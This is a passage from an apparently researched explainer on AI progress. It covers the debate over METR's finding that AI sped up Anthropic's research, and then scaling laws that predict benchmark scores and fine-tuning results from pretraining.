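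The redactions weaken the claim about causes more than the claim about speed. Anyone can partly check a rise in AECI scores by testing Anthropic's models once they are released, but nobody can check the 80% without the split between compute, data and algorithms. METR's guess still has some value, because its staff saw that evidence and Anthropic did not control their conclusions. But METR's team disagreed internally, and much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the report's opening on uncutnews.ch.

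### How Anthropic can speed up while the public frontier stays steady

A company can double its own pace without changing how fast the public frontier advances. For example, a hypothetical company might have been gaining 11 points a year before it doubled its pace, while the public frontier gained 15.

| | October 2025 | October 2026 | Gain | Relative to 11 a year | Relative to 15 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
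| Public frontier | 150 | 165 | 15 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Company's best public model | 146 | 165 | 19 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Company's best model, public or not | 146 | 167 | 21 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

There are signs that Anthropic has caught up with the frontier, has an unreleased model slightly ahead of it, and was previously improving slowly, though the evidence is stronger for some of these than for others. Together, they would explain why Anthropic's pace has nearly doubled even though it is only modestly faster than the industry's.

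Anthropic has stronger models than it has released. METR examined three unreleased ones, whose training finished between July and October. According to Mowshowitz, the estimated acceleration was about 1.7 in the system card (the technical report a developer publishes with a model) for a recent Claude Haiku model, and including recent internal models raised it to about 1.9. Most of the measured acceleration was therefore present without the internal models. Including unreleased models raises the growth rate only if their lead over public ones widens. If the invented company had also had a hidden model 2 points ahead in October 2025, its gain would have been 19 points instead of 21.

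Anthropic has also nearly caught up with OpenAI. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Anthropic's best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 140 on Anthropic's own index against 149 for o3. By September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 was 2 points behind GPT-6 Astra on the ECI. The two indices may not match exactly, but these scores suggest that Anthropic closed the gap by about 5 points a year. Since the frontier was rising by 15 points a year, Anthropic's best models improved by about 20 points a year.

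METR warns that it may overestimate the acceleration if Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 was unusually low, according to uncutnews.ch. The evidence that it was low is mixed. On the company's index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in June 2024 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 140 in February 2025, a pace of 15 points a year. That is no slower than the frontier, though eight months is a short period for calculating a rate.

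The choice of baseline also affects whether Anthropic has reached the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its models. By Cotra's account, Anthropic reaches it when progress runs at twice the *fastest* sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. The company said in its share-sale filing in November that it "may imminently meet" this definition. Cotra thinks it already has. METR's estimate compares progress with the rate before October 2025, and its interval includes values above and below 2, so it is too imprecise to settle the matter.

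The acceleration could also be a one-time jump rather than a lasting change of slope. Overcoming Bias' *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* lists this among the rival interpretations of METR's result, along with saturating benchmarks, tuning to the metrics, and a shift of training compute towards reinforcement learning. If the company normally gains 11 points a year, a jump of 10 more would also produce a gain of 21 in one year. The company would then gain 11 points the following year, whereas it would gain 21 again if the slope had changed.

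Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, but he thinks the internal models rule this out. The internal models are good evidence against a single jump because capabilities kept rising after Mythos. However, a few models trained within about four months can't establish a new long-run rate.

### Did spending drive it?

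The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has sped up, but argue that each unit of it has cost more than the last. According to Noahpinion's summary, they also fit an economic model of AI research and conclude that ideas are probably getting harder to find. On this view, companies are moving faster because they are putting in more resources, and progress will keep accelerating only as long as they can keep putting in more. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports that sceptics of METR's study make a similar objection, that spending on compute is growing even faster than Anthropic's capabilities.

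Capability rises with the logarithm of compute, so if spending grows fourfold every year, capability improves at a steady pace and each point costs more than the last. Rising spending can explain faster progress only if spending is growing faster than it did before.

Revenue growth across the frontier companies has sped up, and more revenue pays for more compute. According to *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026), their combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But much of the acceleration came from Anthropic's growing share of the total. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, against three- to fourfold for OpenAI, so the total can accelerate without any company growing faster than before. These figures therefore don't show that Anthropic's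 own inputs sped up in October 2025.

METR's finding on training compute counts against the simplest version of the spending argument, but training compute is only one input. A company can run more experiments, hire more researchers, or give a larger share of its compute to reinforcement learning while its training compute grows at the old rate. Xataka mentions hiring as another possible cause. Under Cotra's formula, eight times as much experiment compute would have the same effect as eight times as much labour. An eightfold increase would be a large departure from trend, but smaller increases in several inputs could together produce much of the same effect. METR saw data on many of these inputs and still attributed most of the speedup to AI, which is a reason to think the other inputs fall short of explaining it, but Anthropic removed the figures that would show by how much.

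AI can also make a real contribution to progress even as new ideas get harder to find. Cotra starts from the same premise as Garicano and Imas and concludes that AI's help must keep growing just to hold the new pace. Progress speeds up again if that help grows faster than ideas get harder, and slows down if it grows more slowly. METR saw no significant bottleneck in compute, data or algorithmic progress for the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more data. In September, before METR's findings came out, Naam estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the effect of AI on its own improvement would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He could be right even if METR is right about the doubling, because the pace can double once without each improvement in AI producing another at least as large.

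Anthropic's own accounts have not resolved the question. METR also compared Anthropic's public August risk report with the private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions in the statement carried by ETV Bharat, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised a separate analysis from Anthropic within weeks, including where the company stands against its own threshold.

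## Can task scores be predicted from pretraining?

The growth rates above describe existing models, but a developer deciding whether to pay for a large training run wants to know beforehand what the model will be able to do. Many forecasts start by predicting pretraining loss because it is the easiest quantity to predict.

### From compute to loss

Loss falls along a smooth curve as training compute grows. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, give a common form of the law:

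L(C) = h + c / C^γ.

Here C is training compute, and developers estimate h, c and γ from small training runs. The number h is a floor that extra compute can't lower, because the next word of a text is never fully predictable. If γ were 0.1, ten times the compute would shrink the part of the loss above the floor by 21%, and a hundred times by 37%. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, the law holds over many orders of magnitude, so a developer can use small models to predict the loss of a large one.

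The formula works best when developers divide compute sensibly between parameters and data. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, outperformed Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and used the same compute but a quarter of the data. Many forecasters therefore use a version of the formula with separate terms for parameters and data.

Pretraining loss doesn't translate directly into a task score because it averages over all the tokens in a sample of text, and few of those tokens depend on, say, algebra. Most benchmarks also give credit only for right answers, so a model can improve for a long time before its score moves. On a four-choice question, for example, raising the right answer's probability from 1% to 10% doesn't raise the score if a wrong answer still has 15%.

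### From loss to accuracy

The traditional approach, as *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) calls it, predicts loss from compute, then converts the loss to accuracy with an S-shaped curve. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* on two open models from the OLMo 2 family, one with 7 billion parameters trained on about 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion.

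They first trained a "ladder" of 16 small models on the same mixture of data. They used four model sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and trained each size on four different amounts of data. Training all 16 took less than 1% of the compute used to train the two large models.

Instead of the loss on general text, they used a *task loss*: the negative log-probability of the correct answer, divided by its length in bytes. They scored accuracy by computing this loss for each possible answer and taking the answer with the lowest loss as the model's choice. For MMLU, the ladder gave

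task loss = 38.07 / N^0.23 + 100.09 / D^0.24 + 0.45,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For the 7-billion model, the three terms are about 0.21, 0.09 and 0.45, which add up to 0.75. The second formula turns this loss, L, into accuracy:

accuracy = 1 − 0.74 / (1 + e^(−4.83 × (L − 0.62))).

At a very high loss this gives 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. At a loss of 0.75 it gives about 52%. The published parameters are rounded. With the exact ones, Bhagia and colleagues predicted the model's actual score of about 49% to within 0.6 points.

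They did the same for seven other multiple-choice benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Error in task loss, 13B model | Error in score, 7B model | Error in score, 13B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.2% | 0.6 points | 0.3 points |
| PIQA | 2.7% | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Social IQa | 3.6% | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2% | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 18.5% | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.9% | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 16.0% | 8.0 | 10.0 |
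| ARC-Challenge | 9.4% | 10.4 | 11.1 |

The average error is 3.8 points for the smaller model and 4.2 for the larger. That accuracy is impressive for 1% of the compute, but a 10-point error on ARC would be too large for many decisions.

An error in the predicted loss changes the predicted score more when the curve relating loss to accuracy is steep. On CommonsenseQA the curve is shallow, and an error of 0.1 in the loss changes the predicted score by at most 5 points. On ARC-Challenge the same error can change it by nearly 12 points. On OpenBookQA the predicted loss was nearly right, and most of the error came from converting loss to accuracy.

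Bhagia and colleagues looked for a way to identify in advance the tasks whose scores would be hard to predict. Across ten tasks, they found a correlation of 0.82 between how much the loss of their largest ladder model fluctuated near the end of training and the error in converting loss to accuracy. The ten included two tasks that they had left out of the main test for being noisy. Without one of these, WinoGrande, the figures in their table give a correlation of only about 0.33, so the fluctuations are a weak warning sign.

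The choice of loss also affects accuracy. Replacing task loss with loss on general web text cut the error on ARC-Challenge for the 7-billion-parameter model from 10.4 points to 0.9, and the average error over all eight benchmarks fell to about 2.0. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the average fell to about 3.5. The paper still recommends task loss because it did better on MMLU and HellaSwag, which have far more questions than the other benchmarks. But a forecaster has to choose a loss before knowing the real scores, so taking the best result for each benchmark overstates how well the method would do in practice.

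Researchers also can't use small models to predict large models' scores in every question format. When the prompt lists the options and the model has to reply with a letter, models with fewer than several billion parameters tend to guess at random. Bhagia and colleagues could predict MMLU scores in that format to within 0.4 points, but only by using early checkpoints (saved copies) of the large models. For the 7-billion-parameter model, they needed data from the first half of its training run, so a developer could use such a forecast to help decide whether to continue training, but not whether to start.

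A more recent forecast of a combined score was accurate. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) predicts 0.3837 on CORE, a set of 22 tasks, for a model trained with 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the model scored 0.3865. The method predicts 17 of the tasks separately and scales up their average to estimate the full score. Errors on individual tasks can cancel in the average, so an accurate combined score doesn't mean that each task was predictable. The run was also far smaller than frontier runs, the largest known of which, for Grok 4, used about 400,000 times as much compute.

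### Why the wrong answers matter

The task loss depends only on the probability of the correct answer. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues show in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) why this isn't enough to predict whether a model answers correctly. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 and three wrong answers 0.2 each, it is right. If one of the wrong answers gets 0.5 instead, the model is wrong, although its task loss is the same.

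More compute can even make the loss better and the answer worse. In this invented example, the probabilities are small because a model can continue a question in many ways that are not on the list of options:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Probability of the likeliest wrong answer | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Probability of the other two together | 0.01 | 0.01 |
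| Loss on the correct answer | 3.91 | 3.22 |
| Correct answer's share among the four options | 50% | 40% |
| Result | Right | Wrong |

The larger model has learned what plausible answers look like, so it assigns more probability to plausible wrong answers as well as to the right one. Schaeffer and colleagues found that in real models, the probabilities of right and wrong answers both tended to rise as compute increased, but the probability of the wrong answers varied by orders of magnitude for a given probability of the right one.

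They measured the effect with five families of open models and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how closely a model's score correlated with its training compute within a family. On ARC-Challenge, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. When they divided the correct answer's probability by the total probability of the listed options, only 40% of questions had a correlation above 0.75. Scoring answers as right or wrong lowered the correlations further. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

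Converting a probability into a right-or-wrong result discards information, so some loss of correlation is unavoidable. But the drop from 90% to 40% happened before that conversion, so the wrong answers must have caused it.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that averaging over many questions doesn't cancel these effects. The ladder's results suggest that this hinders prediction less on some benchmarks than on others. Bhagia and colleagues ignored the wrong answers and still predicted MMLU scores to within a point, probably because the small and large models had learned from the same data and tended to assign similar probabilities to the wrong answers.

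Bhagia and colleagues tried to fix this by adding the wrong answers to the loss. The new loss was easier to convert to accuracy, and the average relative error of that step fell from 3.6% to 2.75%. But the new loss had to be predicted very precisely. On PIQA, which has two options per question, a loss of 0.69 corresponds to guessing (50% accuracy) and a loss of 0.65 to 83% accuracy. Small errors in the predicted loss became large errors in the predicted score, and the error on MMLU grew from under 1 point to 9 or 10.

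### How often a simple law fits

Bhagia and colleagues chose eight tasks and left out two noisy ones, so their results don't show how common predictable tasks are. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks on which Gadre and colleagues had tested models of many sizes in 2024. They checked whether each task's score improved linearly with a simple transformation of the loss, such as its exponential. It did on 18 tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, the score fell as the loss improved, rose and then fell, was noisy, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then jumped.

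The 39% figure is for straight-line laws. An S-curve like the ladder's might fit some of the tasks with a sudden rise, but it can't predict the rise if all the small models score at chance level, because their scores don't show where the curve will turn upwards.

Whether a task scales predictably also depends on how it is tested. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used, and found that three scaled differently in the two studies. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one study but followed a clean scaling law in the other, where the questions had more answer options. BoolQ seemed to have no trend in one study because that study's models covered too small a range of losses. Some of the 28 irregular tasks might therefore look regular with other models or another format, and some of the 18 regular tasks might look irregular.

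Even the ranking of two training datasets can depend on the text used to measure loss. Lourie and colleagues used CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, to compare models trained on two datasets, RedPajama and C4. When they measured loss on C4, the RedPajama models scored better at a given loss, but the order reversed when they measured loss on computer code.

These results are consistent if loss predicts task scores only when the training data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues showing that models with the same pretraining data and equal loss have similar capabilities, even if they differ in size and architecture. A developer can meet this condition by training its small and large models on one dataset. But different companies train on different data, so a lower loss at one company than at another is poor evidence of a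 better model.

Researchers have also tested these methods mostly on fairly easy questions. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), nobody had tested the earlier laws on graduate-level science or olympiad programming, which are closer to the tasks on which developers now want to forecast performance.

### Predicting hard tests from easy ones

Few outsiders can afford to train a ladder of models. In 2024, Ruan and colleagues proposed *observational scaling laws*, which use models that others have already trained. They collected scores for 77 base models from 21 families on eight common benchmarks, then applied principal component analysis, which Epoch AI also used to look for patterns in its own scores. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variation between models, and the first three about 97%. They interpret the three as general ability,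 reasoning and programming.

The method treats these components as a model's capabilities, S, and connects them to compute on one side and to harder tasks on the other:

S = θ × log C + ν,

logit(score) = β × S + α.

The numbers θ and ν differ between families, because some developers get more capability out of each operation, while β and α depend only on the task. Two models with the same S should therefore get the same score on the task, even if one needed ten times as much compute.

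Within each family, the first component closely followed the logarithm of compute, with an R² above 0.9. Most families have only three to five model sizes, though, and a straight line can easily fit so few points.

The predictions of hard tasks are better evidence. Ruan and colleagues fitted the second formula to 47 models trained with no more than 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, the compute of Llama 2 7B, and predicted the scores of 30 larger ones. For two arithmetic tasks, they used only models with up to a quarter of that compute. They included tasks, such as unscrambling words, that other researchers had called "emergent" because ability seemed to appear suddenly at some scale. With many models on one scale, the sudden jumps became steep but smooth curves, and the weaker models were often enough to predict where the curves would rise. Predictions from compute alone were much worse.

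They also published their formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The formulas predicted scores well on the four emergent tasks, and because they were already public, nobody could have adjusted them to fit the new results.

The same approach predicted how much a model gains from writing out its reasoning before answering a mathematics problem, and this gain grew as models improved. It also predicted GPT-4's agent scores from those of weaker models.

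But in all these tests, the method used the larger models' real scores on the eight common benchmarks. It predicted scores on a hard benchmark from scores on easy ones, which is useful when a new model comes out and nobody has run the hard benchmark yet. To forecast the score of a model that doesn't exist yet, one must first predict S from compute, which requires θ and ν for the model's family. For a new training method, nobody knows these numbers until the developer has trained several models with it.

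### The best score that a compute budget allows

Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem of differing families by asking what the best models achieve at each level of pretraining compute. They combined about 5,000 models from a public leaderboard with more than 2,000 that they tested themselves. Most had gone through some form of post-training, and many shared a base model. For each benchmark, they estimated the score that 98% of models with a given compute stay at or below:

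boundary = y₀ + H × σ(a + b × log₁₀ C).

Here σ is the logistic function, C is the compute used to pretrain the base model, y₀ is the lowest value and H is the height of the rise. They fitted the curve's four parameters by penalising it about 49 times as heavily for passing below a model's score as for passing the same distance above it (0.98 / 0.02 = 49). This pushes the curve up towards the best models' scores.

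They didn't use the highest score because a single model's result can be misleading. One model built on Llama 3.2 1B scored 83% on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, and 48% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark. The next-best scores from models with the same base were 36% and 8%. A real improvement that large would probably have spread to other models, so overfitting to the tests or leaked answers are more likely explanations.

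For a budget of 10²⁴ FLOP, they estimate these boundaries:

| Benchmark | Attainable score | Did earlier boundaries hold for later models? |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83% | Less well |
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 70% | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 56% | Yes |
| MATH level 5 (hard mathematics) | 54% | No |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 54% | Yes |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42% | Yes |

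The researchers tested whether the boundaries last by splitting the leaderboard models into four periods between mid-2022 and March 2025, fitting the curves to one period and checking them on the next. If a boundary still holds, 98% of the new models should fall at or below it. On BBH, MMLU-Pro, MuSR and GPQA, the actual share differed from 98% by less than 2 percentage points.

This check is good at finding boundaries that are too low, but not ones that are too high. If the boundary were 100% on every benchmark, all the models would score at or below it, and the result would miss the target by only 2 percentage points. The fitting penalty is a better guide because it also rises when a curve lies far above the scores. For models in the next period, the penalty was about 21% lower with the S-curve than with a constant boundary that ignored compute. Knowing the compute therefore helps, but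 much of the variation remains unexplained.

Zhang and colleagues also left out later models whose compute fell outside the range of the earlier ones. Their test therefore shows whether a boundary holds for a few months within that range, but not whether it can predict the results of a run ten times larger. They also evaluated some models themselves, which extends the period to March 2026. Boundaries from the leaderboard mostly held for these models too, again with mathematics as the main exception.

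In mathematics, the boundary rose mainly at high levels of compute. In a separate analysis by model size, the attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% on MATH level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro between the start and end of the data.

The rise on MMLU-Pro is consistent with the stable boundary for that test, because newer models of the same size often train on more tokens and so use more compute. More compute alone can't explain the rise in mathematics. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens would use about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the budget for which the table lists 54%. The 54% comes from a curve fitted across periods, so it is already far too low as a limit for new models.

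Leaked test questions could account for some of the gain. Zhang and colleagues tested for leaks on a different test, the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, by comparing models' results with what their scores on an older test would predict. Models released after the competition did slightly better than predicted, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). With 90 models, the analysis could have missed a modest effect, and it doesn't rule out leaked MATH questions.

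### What a forecast misses without post-training

Zhang and colleagues also compared base models with the boundary for post-trained ones. Base models were close to it on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH level 5 and IFEval. A forecast of a base model's score therefore predicts the post-trained model's score reasonably well on tests of knowledge, but it would be much too low for mathematics and following instructions.

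Base models trained with more compute often scored lower than those trained with less, while the best scores among post-trained models rose much more steadily with compute. This may be because a base model's score depends partly on how well it handles the test's format, and post-training can improve that.

Forecasts of frontier models' scores that ignore post-training can be off by about a year of progress. Any formula that uses only pretraining loss would predict about the same score for GPT-4o and o1, but they are 15.5 points apart on Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI. The public frontier takes about a year to rise that far on Epoch AI's own ECI.

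The boundaries reflect post-training as developers practised it when the models came out. The horizontal axis counts only pretraining compute, so a model given ten times as much reinforcement learning has the same position on it. Better post-training would therefore raise the boundary at a fixed pretraining budget, as happened in mathematics. The current boundary is a cautious estimate of what the best version of a planned model could score in a year's time, but an optimistic one for an ordinary version, since only about one model in fifty exceeds it.

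## How much of a base model's improvement survives fine-tuning?

Many organisations take a model that someone else has trained and train it further on examples of one task, such as translating contracts. This is supervised fine-tuning, as in the developer's own post-training, but on a narrower task. A better base model usually gives a better result, but the gain shrinks as the organisation collects more task data. In a few documented cases, a better base model gave a worse fine-tuned model.

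### Pretraining as a substitute for task data

In 2021, researchers at OpenAI expressed the benefit of pretraining as the amount of task data it replaces. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained models of many sizes to predict Python code. Some models started from scratch and others had first learned from ordinary text. The researchers then worked out how much extra Python a model trained from scratch would have needed to match the loss of a pretrained model of the same size. They call this amount the effective data transferred, D_T, and found that

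D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β,

where D_F is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, in characters, and N is the number of parameters. For pretraining on text, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38. A model with a billion parameters and a million characters of Python therefore has

D_T = 19,000 × (10⁶)^0.18 × (10⁹)^0.38 ≈ 19,000 × 12 × 2,630 ≈ 600 million characters.

Pretraining was worth 600 times as much Python as the model actually received. With more Python, the same formula gives:

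| Python used for fine-tuning | Extra Python that pretraining replaces | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million characters | 600 million | 600 |
| 10 million | 910 million | 91 |
| 100 million | 1.4 billion | 14 |

Ten times as much Python raises D_T only 1.5-fold (10^0.18), so the ratio falls by a factor of 6.6 at each step.

A larger pretrained model learns more from the same task data. D_T is the extra Python data that a model of the same size trained from scratch would need to match the pretrained one. Ten times the parameters multiply D_T by 2.4, about as much as fine-tuning on a hundred times more Python would. Pretrained models kept improving with size on a small dataset where models trained from scratch stopped improving.

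The formula also implies that a better-matched base model's advantage shrinks as the fine-tuning data grows. Hernandez and colleagues pretrained a second set of models on half text and half code in other programming languages, which gave a k of 210,000 and an α of 0.096. For a model with a billion parameters, pretraining on this mix replaces 3.5 times as much Python as pretraining on text alone when the fine-tuning data is a million characters, but only 2.4 times as much when it is a hundred million.

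The formula holds only while task data are scarce. When Python data were plentiful, small pretrained models never caught up with models of the same size trained from scratch, an effect the researchers call "ossification". They did little to tune the fine-tuning settings, so better settings might have avoided it. They also tested only one target, Python, and no supervised tasks.

### Model size, pretraining data or task data

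Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, compared these three factors on translation and summarisation, using models with 1 to 16 billion parameters. (They are a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who estimated the best scores a compute budget allows.) They fitted the formula

loss = A / (X^α × D^β) + E,

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples, E is a floor, and X is either the model's size or its number of pretraining tokens. A larger exponent means that doubling that factor helps more.

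Model size usually had a larger exponent than pretraining data. The researchers varied the amount of pretraining data by using checkpoints from partway through the training of a 1-billion-parameter model. Such checkpoints are usually worse than models whose training was planned to end at that point, which would exaggerate the benefit of further pretraining. The advantage of size over data may therefore be larger than they measured.

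How much extra task data helps depends on the fine-tuning method. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the parameters, while LoRA freezes them and trains small added matrices, equal to about 0.19% of the parameters in the 1-billion-parameter model. Full fine-tuning gained more from extra examples than LoRA did. With LoRA, a better base model helped more than a proportional increase in examples, and enlarging the added matrices hardly helped. The researchers suggest LoRA or a similar method for a few thousand examples and full fine-tuning for millions. An organisation that uses LoRA on a small dataset can therefore expect to gain more from the next base model than from collecting a little more data.

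Because the formula multiplies the two factors, a better base model removes a fixed percentage of the loss above the floor. Suppose α is 0.15 and a company switches to a model 16 times as large, which removes about a third of that loss. The loss might fall from 0.6 to 0.4 with few fine-tuning examples but only from 0.3 to 0.2 with many, which is half the gain. If the two factors were added instead, the gain would be the same in both cases. On English-to-German translation, the multiplied version predicted held-out results better when model size varied (average error 0.0048 against 0.0079), but the two versions tied when pretraining data varied. The evidence that more fine-tuning data shrinks the gain is therefore stronger for larger models than for more pretraining data.

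A later formula includes a limit on what pretraining can do. In *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024), the loss after p tokens of pretraining and f examples of fine-tuning is

loss = (G + A / p^α) / f^β + E.

More pretraining shrinks the A term towards zero but doesn't change G, whose contribution to the loss only task data can reduce. The formula implies that a given amount of pretraining has the same effect as multiplying the task data by a fixed factor, however much task data there is. This factor can't exceed ((G + A) / G)^(1/β), which is about 10 if G equals A and β is 0.3. A fixed factor contradicts the 2021 result, in which the factor fell from 600 to 14 as task data increased. But both formulas imply that a better base model lowers the loss by less when task data are plentiful.

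With enough fine-tuning data, the benefit of more pretraining can almost disappear. In *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*, Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on translation. They measured quality mainly with BLEU, which counts the short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. Models fine-tuned on the full 3 billion tokens of English-German translations scored highest, but their scores were roughly the same however long the pretraining had been, and barely better than with none. Few organisations have that much task data, so most should benefit more from additional pretraining.

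### Mismatched pretraining

Isik and colleagues also found cases where more pretraining lowered the quality of the fine-tuned model. They pretrained a model on English alone and fine-tuned it on 42 million or 210 million tokens of English-French translations. BLEU rose with more pretraining at first, then became erratic and sometimes fell. The loss on the same task kept improving, so a developer who watched only the loss would not have noticed that more pretraining had stopped helping.

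Pretraining on German alone or Romanian alone caused the same problem for English-French translation, but pretraining on French alone did not. Having the output language in the pretraining data may matter more than having the input language.

That can't be the whole explanation, because English-German translation improved steadily even when the pretraining data contained only French or only Romanian. Isik and colleagues devised a score for how well the pretraining languages match a task, and both of these cases score zero. So a poor match is a warning sign, but it doesn't reliably predict failure. They recommend fine-tuning several checkpoints during pretraining and checking whether translation quality is still rising smoothly.

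### Too much pretraining

Even suitable pretraining data can become harmful in large amounts. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, took checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. They chose the best learning rate for each checkpoint. (The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters.)

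The base model kept improving throughout pretraining. After fine-tuning, however, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did worse than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, by up to 3% on AlpacaEval, which tests instruction following, and by about 2% on ARC, a set of science questions. Its overall results were no better than those of a checkpoint pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens, so none of the improvement from the second half of pretraining survived fine-tuning.

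Springer and colleagues call this *catastrophic overtraining* and attribute it to "progressive sensitivity". The longer a model has trained, the more damage a change of a given size does to what it has learned. These invented figures show how that can produce a turning point:

| Pretraining tokens | Loss before fine-tuning | Damage from fine-tuning | Loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 2.60 | 0.04 | 2.64 |
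| 2 trillion | 2.50 | 0.08 | 2.58 |
| 3 trillion | 2.45 | 0.16 | 2.61 |

The base model improves in every row, but from 2 to 3 trillion tokens the damage grows faster than the base model improves.

The researchers also analysed a simple linear network, which learns the strongest patterns in its data first. Learning a pattern of strength s lowers the loss by s². But if someone then adds random noise to the parameters, having learned that pattern raises the loss by c × s, where c depends on the amount of noise. Learning the pattern therefore lowers the final loss only if s is greater than c. Since the patterns get weaker as training goes on, each new one eventually raises the final loss. Real fine-tuning changes the parameters less randomly than noise does, but small language models behaved similarly when the researchers fine-tuned them with a fixed learning rate.

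A lower fine-tuning learning rate reduces the damage but may leave the model worse at the new task. Overtraining therefore does no harm if the best learning rate falls quickly enough as pretraining gets longer. In some of the small-model experiments, the best rate did not fall quickly enough, and longer pretraining made results worse even with the best rate for the task.

Springer and colleagues did not see the effect in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. In the 1-billion-parameter model it appeared at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per parameter, while the larger models had only about 430 per parameter. If the effect depends on this ratio, which nobody has shown, a 7-billion-parameter model would reach the turning point at around 17 trillion tokens, not far above the 15 trillion used to train Llama 3 8B. The drop of 2 or 3% is also small, and it comes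 from comparing checkpoints of one model, so it gives no reason to expect a new generation of models, with better data and methods, to be worse for fine-tuning than the last.

### Tokens or learning rate?

Developers usually lower the learning rate during pretraining, so OLMo-1B's later checkpoints had trained at lower rates as well as on more tokens. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue that the falling rate is a main cause. They estimated each checkpoint's sharpness, which is how much its predictions change when its parameters shift slightly.

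The developers of two of the tested models, SmolLM3 3B and Apertus 8B, kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and then lowered it. Sharpness stayed flat during the constant phase and rose steeply once the rate fell. In SmolLM3, the damage from fine-tuning jumped at the same point. If the number of tokens were the only cause, the damage should have grown during the constant phase too.

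This is good evidence that the learning rate matters, though Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that it is a correlation. The number of tokens may also matter. Springer and colleagues lowered the rate to zero for every model in their controlled experiments, and the models trained on more tokens were still more fragile. However, the longer runs also spent more steps at low rates, so those experiments don't fully separate the two causes.

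How fine-tuning begins also matters. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, repeated the OLMo-1B experiment but moved gradually from the pretraining data to the instruction data instead of switching at once. The later checkpoints then lost less of their ability, and the models still learned the new task well. Mixing in a fixed share of pretraining data throughout also helped. At least part of the harm is therefore avoidable. But many developers release a model's weights without its pretraining data, so outsiders may have to find a substitute.

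Most people fine-tune a model that has already had post-training, and fine-tuning can also undo some of what post-training added. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes mixing some of the post-training data into pretraining, a remedy that only the original developer can apply. In all four setups tested, models trained this way kept more of their post-training gains for a given amount of learning on the new task. Since post-training accounts for much of the recent progress at the frontier, two models with equal benchmark scores could keep quite different shares of that progress after fine-tuning.

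### Distillation

Frontier gains can also reach a small model through distillation. The developer gives a strong model many problems, collects its written reasoning and answers, usually discards the bad ones, and fine-tunes the small model on the rest. The small model can therefore improve when the strong one does, even if its own base model stays the same.

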